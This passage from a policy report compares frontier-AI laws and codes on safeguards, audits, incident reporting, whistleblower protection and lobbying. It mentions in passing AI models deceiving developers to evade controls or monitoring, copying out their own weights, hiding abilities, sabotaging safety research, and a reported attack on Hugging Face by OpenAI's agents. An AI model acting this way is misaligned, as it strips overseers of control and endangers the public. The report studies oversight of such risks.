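SB 1047's attribution duty and customer checks do not appear in California's SB 53, the two versions of RAISE published by the New York State Senate, or the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315. As with shutdown, a developer can still bind itself by promising logs or watermarks in its safety framework. The three enacted laws regulate only frontier developers, so cloud companies have no comparable duty to check their customers. A company that both develops models and rents out computers needs a framework for its own models, but does not have to check who else is training one on its machines.

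As a result, a state may learn late about a new developer. New York and Illinois will require only large frontier developers to register, so a start-up could rent the computing power for a frontier model without officials noticing until it released the model and published its transparency report. SB 1047 would have let California look for such a company in the records of the few cloud providers able to serve it.

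### New York's "appropriate safeguards"

RAISE, as passed in June 2025, required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. It did not specify any technique or define "appropriate".

SB 1047 had a similar clause but required only "reasonable care" to implement the safeguards. The difference could have mattered if a developer followed expert advice in choosing a filter, but users still got dangerous answers by writing in a rare language. In California, the developer could have defended itself by showing that it chose and tested the filter carefully. New York could have argued that the safeguard was inappropriate regardless of the developer's care.

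When Governor Hochul signed the act, she criticised it in a memorandum for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto it unless California's law replaced the entire text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to adopt much of California's wording and keep several of the original provisions.

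The safeguards clause was not among them. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment instead requires a developer to describe in detail how it handles "applying mitigations" in response to its risk assessments. That phrase, which also appears in the Illinois act, is no more specific than the safeguards clause about which safeguards a model needs. The amendment addresses the governor's complaint by having each developer supply the specifics in its own framework, where the company can then read its duties.

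### Why the state laws seldom name a technique

Safeguard methods change faster than legislatures can amend the law, so the main objection to writing particular tests into a statute also applies to safeguards. The New York Senate introduced its version of RAISE in March 2025, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. A filtering method named in the original bill would be 21 months old before any developer had to use it. States also copy one another's wording, so an outdated method could end up in several statutes, and each legislature would have to amend its own.

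The right safeguard also depends on how the model is released. A law requiring output filters would suit a model that people use online, but would do little for one whose weights anyone can download.

SB 1047 would have dealt with this through yearly guidance, which could have named techniques and revised them. A new nine-member board, including experts in AI safety and weapons and representatives of the AI industry and the open-source community, would have had to approve the guidance. The customer checks were the exception, because the bill itself detailed them, down to credit card numbers. That fits the argument about change, since ways of identifying a customer change far more slowly than ways of controlling a model.

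A statute can name techniques without requiring them. The EU Code's list is open-ended, and its last item covers methods that its drafters could not foresee. Signatories can ignore any of the eight examples that becomes obsolete and use a better method without waiting for an amendment. The list also gives a new developer a starting point and the AI Office an obvious set of questions to ask.

California's SB 1047 defined "post-training modification" with an open list of examples, including fine-tuning, giving a model access to tools, and removing its safeguards. The bill therefore listed several changes that could make a model more dangerous, but left the choice of safeguards to the developer and later guidance. A state could have added similar examples to the term "appropriate safeguards", which would have met part of Hochul's objection without requiring any particular technique.

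Examples alone are weaker than the Code's list of security measures, though. A signatory that does not encrypt its weights as the Code specifies must normally explain what it does instead, but one that does not filter its training data needs only to show that the mitigations it did choose are appropriate. A legislature could require developers to give a reason, which a regulator could examine, for leaving out any safeguard on the list, while still letting them use newer methods.

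## Independent audits and outside evaluation

When a developer writes its own framework and runs its own tests, it is also the main source of evidence about both. Legislators have tried to bring in two kinds of outsiders. Auditors check whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires, while outside evaluators test the model itself to find out whether it is dangerous.

If a developer promises in its framework to run a two-week biology test before every release, an auditor would read the records, interview the staff who ran the test and check that senior managers saw the results in time. An evaluator would get access to the model and try to extract dangerous help from it. A developer can pass the audit with a dangerous model if it promised little in its framework. It can also fail because someone skipped a promised test, even when the model is harmless.

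| Text | Audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Every year | Not required |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Not required | Not required |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE | Not required | Left to the developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Left to the developer's framework |
| EU Code | Outside assurance "as appropriate" | Required before release, with two exceptions |
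| White House accord of 2026 | Voluntary pledge to have an outsider assess internal controls | No separate pledge |

### The annual audit in SB 1047

Under the final text of SB 1047, developers of covered models would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The bill required auditors to follow "best practices for auditors" but did not license them or say what kind of firm could do the work, so an accountancy firm, a security company or a non-profit testing group could all have been hired. A state agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules on matters such as auditors' independence, so the first year's auditors would probably have worked without them.

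The developer had to give the auditor whatever unredacted material the job required. The auditor then had to write a report containing:

- a detailed assessment of what the developer had done to comply;
- any breaches, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

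The developer had to publish the audit report and send a copy to the attorney general. It could redact passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the attorney general could ask for the full version. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, the same maximum as for a cloud company that failed to check its customers.

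This audit would have come closer to a judgement on safety than the word "compliance" suggests, because the auditor had to check all the developer's main duties, including taking reasonable care and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a company had tested a model for two days when its competitors took a month, the auditor could hardly have certified compliance without deciding whether two days was enough.

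The audit's weakness was that it was annual and not tied to releases, so a model could have been in public use for most of a year before an auditor looked at how the company had tested it.

### New York, California and Michigan

New York's RAISE bill also required an annual third-party audit when legislators introduced it in March 2025. The legislature removed that requirement before both houses passed the bill in June as S6953-B, and the amendment Governor Hochul negotiated months later did not restore it.

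California's SB 53, introduced by Senator Wiener, gained an audit requirement in July 2025 that would have taken effect in 2030, but legislators removed it before sending the bill to the governor in September. The July text required the auditor to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and to identify any passages too unclear to judge compliance. The second task would have been useful against vague protocols, because if a company promised only to use "suitable" methods, its auditor would have had to report that the promise was impossible to check.

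The enacted law keeps only the duty to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a model.

Michigan's HB 4668 would require annual audits. As in California's July draft, the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own protocol and identify any parts that are too unclear to check.

### Illinois's terms

Illinois is the only state to have enacted an audit requirement. It applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2028, almost eighteen months after the governor signed the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a customer or competitor who suspects a company's audit was inadequate cannot sue under it.

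The act is more specific about who may perform the audit than SB 1047, which left auditor independence to later rules. The auditor must be competent and, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), may not have a financial interest in the developer. Payment may not depend on the result, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains, and the developer must let the auditor see unredacted material.

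According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor examines both the company's compliance with the act and its internal controls. The review of internal controls may be more informative. Even if the act gives an auditor no grounds to call a biology test too short, the auditor could report that the people who run the test have no power to delay a release, or that nobody follows up on their recommendations.

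The public will see only a summary, which the developer must publish within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring. LegiScan reports that the act exempts certain related information from the state's freedom of information law, which may make it harder for journalists to obtain more.

An Illinois audit will matter outside Illinois because developers normally sell the same model throughout the country, and an auditor can't examine a training run for one state only. Companies are also unlikely to leave the state to avoid the audit. In a news report on the signing, Dougherty (2026) cites lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market.

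### The EU Code's outside evaluators

Unlike Illinois, the EU Code does not require an annual compliance audit by an outsider. Each signatory must make someone responsible for assuring the board that its risk management is adequate, with support from an internal audit function and, "as appropriate", outside assurance. The Code's requirements for testing the model are much firmer.

Under Appendix 3 of the Code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the signatory's own tests. They must know the subject, such as virology or hacking, and have experience evaluating models. They also need adequate information security, since a careless evaluator could leak test results or ways around a safeguard. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. It does not settle whether an evaluator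 that earns most of its income from contracts with one developer is financially dependent on it.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model for the risk in question, or if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluators. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A signatory that finds no qualified evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

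Without the second exception, a shortage of evaluators could block every release, but the exception also gives a company some reason not to search very hard. The main check is the report to the AI Office, in which the signatory must include the evaluators' reports or justify their absence. If one company says that no qualified evaluator for cyberattacks exists in the same month that three of its competitors hire one, the Office has reason to question the claim.

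The third draft of the Code made outside assessment a separate commitment, while the final Code puts it in an appendix. The draft was also broader and would have required signatories to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, "including model evaluations", before release. These assessors could have examined the company's threat scenarios and its reasons for considering a risk acceptable. Under the final Code, outside evaluators test the model and the company draws the conclusions. Both versions contain the exceptions for safer models and for companies that look for an outside evaluator but can't find one.

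After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including some with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. This rule protects researchers who might otherwise lose their accounts for trying to make a model misbehave.

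### The White House deadline of 31 December 2026

No federal statute requires frontier developers to hire auditors, but six companies have promised to do so by the end of 2026. The promise began with an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU Code, did not sign it.

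The accord has four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside check, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes the accord's text on the third layer, which requires companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what the controls are intended to do, this is more like an audit against the company's own framework than a test of the model.

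The accord itself set no dates. The administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, agreed dates with the companies at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to hire its auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

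The deadline has no legal basis beyond the companies' own agreement. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted a charter in October. The pledges remain voluntary, however, and a company that only missed the date would face neither a fine nor a deception claim under ordinary consumer law. A company that falsely told its customers it had an auditor might face such a claim.

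The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. An auditor hired early might help write those standards and then judge its own work the following year.

The auditor's purpose is less clear than it was in September. According to the White House statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean observing the models continuously, a much larger task than checking controls periodically. Under the accord, auditors report to the board committee, whereas Illinois will also require a public summary.

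According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two of the bills already before Congress, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations.

### Too few auditors, no standard, and the client pays

Critics of mandatory audits argue that hardly anyone is qualified to perform them, that auditors have no agreed standard to apply, and that companies that choose and pay their auditors will get lenient reports. Supporters concede much of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for such audits, says they will require rapid growth in auditor capacity and credible oversight of the auditors.

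The shortage is more serious for evaluations than for audits. Few people outside the large developers can tell whether a model is hiding an ability or how much it would help someone build a weapon, and developers compete to hire them. A compliance auditor mostly needs to read records, question staff and recognise when a written procedure isn't being followed. Accountancy and security firms already do this in other industries, and could bring in specialists for the technical parts. Demand will also be low at first, because the Illinois act covers only companies above both the computing and revenue thresholds. Firms have a reason to recruit because the work will be compulsory, and a start date well in the future gives them time to do so. The White House's deadline came only four weeks after the task force announced it, though the companies had known since September that they would need an auditor.

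*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels, which would state what a given audit can and cannot conclude. It recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The scale would help readers of a published summary, who otherwise cannot tell whether the auditor spent a week reading documents or months working inside the company. The paper also recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, since a test of one product would miss these.

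However, an agreed scale would not strengthen a weak framework. Having auditors apply SB 1047's standard of reasonable care would have helped, but it would also have made their opinions easier to dispute.

The objection that companies pay their own auditors has the most evidence behind it. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. In response, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but it still let companies pay their own auditors.

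*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of these plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

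Illinois has solved only part of the problem. Its rules prevent an auditor from owning shares in the developer or earning a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer still chooses the auditor, and one that writes a harsh report may not get next year's contract. With so few large developers, losing a single client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income. The state could assign auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers, as in Gujarat, but none of the enacted laws does this. Random assignment would be harder with AI companies than with factories, because more firms might receive unredacted security documents, giving thieves more places to steal them from.

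## Incident reports and whistleblower protection

An auditor comes once a year and works largely from the developer's own records. Between audits, outsiders mostly learn of a failure from the developer or one of its employees. SB 1047, SB 53, both versions of RAISE, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU Code all require incident reports, but the three enacted state laws define incidents so narrowly that few failures qualify. California narrowed protection for employees who speak up, and New York's final law leaves it out.

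### What counts as an incident

SB 1047 required developers to report events that made a disaster more likely. Under the California Legislature's final text, a safety incident was one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through any of the following:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of the model weights, or unauthorised access to them;
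- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm.

Nobody had to be hurt. RAISE as passed in June 2025 used almost the same list and asked for "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk.

SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which AGORA's copy of the act defines as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to, or changing or copying of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
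- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The amended RAISE Act and SB 315 use the same definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four categories require actual harm. Only the last can give early warning, and all its conditions must be met at once. The paper objects that a company often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, without the kind of information that incident reports are meant to provide. California's emergency office decided that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold.

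The definition also produces odd results. A developer must report the theft of a model if the thief uses it to cause a single injury, such as a broken wrist, but probably need not if the thief uses it to cause $900 million of damage and injures nobody, because the damage falls short of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not mention stolen model weights, but the reporting timetable in the EU's Code of Practice includes them under serious cybersecurity breaches, along with cases where a model copies out its own weights.

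### Deadlines and recipients

| Text | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 72 hours | learns of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that it occurred | Attorney general |
| RAISE, June 2025 | 72 hours | as in SB 1047 | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division |
| SB 53 | 15 days | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
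| Amended RAISE | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| The three enacted state laws, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers the danger | Police or another suitable authority |
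| EU Code: disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | the same | The same |
| EU Code: death | 10 days | the same | The same |
| EU Code: other serious harm, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | the same | The same |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many hours it allows. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Hochul described a 72-hour period that began once a developer had determined that an incident had occurred. Under that wording, a company could have gained time by delaying its determination. New York's final law, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, also starts the clock when the developer has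 enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, but the law does not define the term, so a developer could argue that it discovered an incident only when its investigation ended.

A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 with a single 15-day deadline for incident reports, which would go to the attorney general. Committee amendments then added the 24-hour deadline. In New York, a developer that alerts the police within 24 hours must still report to the new office within 72 hours.

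All three enacted state laws require the report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to ask for more, such as how the company detected the problem, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings. The EU Code already requires much more than the state laws. Signatories must describe the chain of events, the harm and their response, and analyse the root cause. They can start with what they know, but must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

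The state duties apply to every frontier developer, including a start-up with little revenue. But SB 53's penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, and the law firm Davis Polk describes New York's the same way. So a small developer that hides an incident breaks the law in both states but doesn't face the $1 million penalty.

### Stolen weights and no injuries

In this example, a large developer discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that someone has copied the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody has been hurt. The developer has signed the EU Code and plans to sell the model in Europe. The table treats all the texts as if they were in force.

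| Text | What is due | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Incident report, if the theft demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Attorney general | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Incident report, on nearly the same condition | Attorney general and homeland security division | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| SB 53 | Nothing | – | – |
| Amended RAISE | Nothing | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | – | – |
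| EU Code | Initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Saturday |

The condition in the first two rows would seldom have excused the developer of a frontier model, since a thief can run the model without its safeguards. A developer might have argued that the theft of a weak model, or of an encrypted copy without the key, did not raise the risk.

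The 24-hour rule in the enacted state laws applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, and stealing model weights does not count as such an incident until someone has been hurt. Even if the thief threatened to use the model against a hospital the next day, the literal wording would not require the developer to warn anyone. Most companies would call the police anyway. The developer's own framework might also promise to notify the authorities, and failing to do so would then be a violation.

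If the model copied itself out by deceiving its monitoring software, the incident could fall under the fourth category, which does not require an injury. If it did, the report would be due by Thursday in New York and Illinois, and by Tuesday of the third week in California.

If the thief used the copy three weeks later and a patient was injured, the theft would become reportable in all three states. But the developer would first have to learn that its stolen model was involved, and it may never learn this because it cannot see what happens on the thief's computers. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring developers to report model theft even without harm. That seems right, because officials can do most to limit the damage in the days after the theft, and a report of a few sentences takes the developer little effort.

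### Whistleblowers in California

SB 1047 protected all of a developer's employees, including corporate officers. It also protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that the developer was breaking its safety duties, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They could report such a risk from any AI model, even one too small for the rest of the bill to cover, and even if the employer had broken no law.

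SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A product engineer who notices that a colleague has switched off a monitoring system may fall outside the definition because safety is not part of the job. A contractor who tests the model would also fall outside it, even though they might know more about the model's dangers than most of the staff.

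The engineer still has some protection. SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees in general when they report violations of law. If the company promised the monitoring system in its published framework, switching it off may be a violation that the engineer can report. If the framework never mentioned the system, the engineer might have only a danger to report, and section 1102.5 gives much less protection for reporting dangers that involve no violation of law.

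SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong rights. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to deal with the problem if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that the disclosure contributed to it. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal and make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees.

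Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. SB 1047 would have required a similar channel that was also open to contractors' employees. Neither text protects people who take their concerns to a journalist.

The whistleblower clause partly makes up for the narrow definition of an incident. In the stolen-weights case, a security specialist at the company could report the theft to the attorney general if it created a specific and substantial danger, even though the company had no duty to report it. That is a lot to expect of one employee, who has to judge whether the danger is great enough and risk their career by reporting it.

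### New York, Illinois and the EU

An early draft of RAISE also barred retaliation. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes a section protecting employees who told their employer or the attorney general about AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee. The section also covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. The final law has no such section. Cooley attributes the removal to the 2026 amendment, but the section was probably removed before the June 2025 vote, because Cooley also attributes the removal of the audit requirement to that amendment, and legislators had taken that requirement out before the vote.

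New York's general labor law partly makes up for the omission. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers more people than SB 53, but it does not require AI developers to set up an anonymous channel with monthly updates.

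That overlap may help explain why whistleblower clauses have done less well than incident reports. Legislators can leave whistleblowing to employment law, whereas no general law requires AI developers to report losing control of a model. Incident reporting also fits laws based on disclosure, and a narrow definition of an incident makes it easier for companies to accept. California kept both measures after they were recommended as priorities by the expert group Newsom convened following his veto, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Illinois also kept both, but its General Assembly's text copies California's narrow definition of a covered employee.

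The third draft of the EU Code made non-retaliation a separate commitment. The final Code lists it as one example of a healthy risk culture, along with telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. This is weaker than SB 53's ban on retaliation because a signatory could try to show a healthy culture in other ways.

EU workers have firmer protection under the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and requires employers to justify any dismissal or other penalty. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers can also go directly to the authorities, and the Commission opened an anonymous reporting tool for the AI Act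 in November 2025. Unlike the Californian texts, the directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Its main limit is that it covers only breaches of EU law, so workers have less protection when they report a danger that EU law doesn't prohibit.

### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect and concerned a safety framework rather than an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's safety framework. The model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. The group said this level required protections against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI disputed this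 reading.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework or making false statements about it, so Bonta's options do not depend on whether the attack met the reporting threshold.

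No penalty or incident report under SB 53 appears to have become public in 2026. Reports may still have been filed, because the act exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from 2027, but Johnson (2025) notes that these will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If very few incidents qualify, even an anonymous summary may have to omit most details to avoid identifying a company.

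Pressure to widen the definition now comes from several sources. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the act, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, Newsom's administration recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

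## Why measures were dropped or softened

Bargaining produced much of what is in these laws, including the narrow definition of an incident that Newsom's administration now wants to widen. Companies, investors, researchers and members of Congress pressed for changes, often just before a committee vote or while a governor was deciding whether to sign. It is fairly easy to tell from their letters who wanted what, but harder to tell why legislators agreed.

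### SB 1047 in the summer of 2024

Meta objected that SB 1047 was premature. It said the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist" and put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers (*Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Washington Examiner).

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Senator Wiener a longer list of objections on 2 August. It argued that start-ups would need expensive lawyers, that company officers would have to swear to guesses about risk under penalty of perjury, and that hackers could exploit a kill switch. Its evidence that the bill covered start-ups was weak, because it cited how many had raised more than $100 million, while the bill's threshold was the cost of training one model. But the firm was right that the July shutdown clause was loosely worded.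 The August amendments tightened that wording and removed the perjury clause.

Academics were divided over the bill. Fei-Fei Li (2024), a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a Fortune commentary that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off, and that students and university researchers would suffer most. The next day, in *Letter to CA state leadership*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

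Anthropic (2024) made the most detailed requests, in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It would not support the bill as it stood, but promised to if the committee made every change it listed. Anthropic wanted developers to write and publish safety protocols and to decide for themselves what went in them. The state would punish dishonesty immediately, but would otherwise mostly wait until after a disaster to examine whether a poor protocol had contributed. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities.

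The committee passed an amended bill in mid-August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with that bill, as Calvin describes it, and with the law California enacted a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the contents of the protocol to the company | No | Yes, within ten topics |
| Limit penalties before any harm occurs | Mostly | Mostly |
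| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Yes, but an existing agency took over some of its powers | Yes |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower clause | No | Yes |
| After a disaster, count the protocol's quality in judging whether the developer took reasonable care | Yes | No |

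Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a second letter, on 21 August, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of the same date, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Amending particular safeguards could not have resolved OpenAI's objection to state regulation itself.

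### Newsom's veto

Newsom had a month to decide on the bill. At a conference on 17 September, he said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that" (Bloomberg, *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill*, 2024). The law firm Covington & Burling notes that he was particularly worried about the open-source community.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, officially for different reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open source or criticise any particular safeguard, and he called for safety protocols and "severe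 consequences for bad actors".

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not fit these objections well. It still selects models by computing power, ignores where a company uses them, and limits its fullest duties to companies with high revenue. It caps penalties at $1 million. The duties it dropped, such as shutdown and the release ban, were ones the veto message had not objected to, so the message does little to explain why they failed. In KQED's *California Blinks*, political scientist Thad Kousser explains the veto more simply, suggesting that a governor who could not judge the technical dispute, and who heard many industry voices predict damage, may have thought a veto was the safer choice.

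### SB 53 and the case for transparency

Newsom asked three experts to study the question again. One of them, Li, had campaigned against the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, published in June. It endorsed no bill, but it gave legislators a different starting point: governments have to act on AI before they have good evidence, and the companies hold most of the evidence that exists. In an index of 14 major developers, the companies averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects after release. If companies had to publish more, outsiders could spot bad practice and legislators could tell whether they needed stricter rules.

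In support of this, the experts cited tobacco companies, which suppressed research on their products, and oil companies, which knew more about climate change than they admitted. In both industries, the public needed information that it could check independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore describe transparency as "often insufficient" without verification. They also do not reject prescriptive rules in general, and point out that builders put up houses every day under California building codes that specify even the height of a stair.

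SB 53 follows the experts' recommendations on published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but follows them less closely on verification, although Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as enacting them. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists third-party risk assessments among the experts' main themes, yet legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. In late August, Wiener was negotiating with technology companies that opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). He also had to win over a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, a few days before the final vote.

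### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, but Governor Hochul did not act on it until December. In the meantime, trade groups including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied her to reject it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

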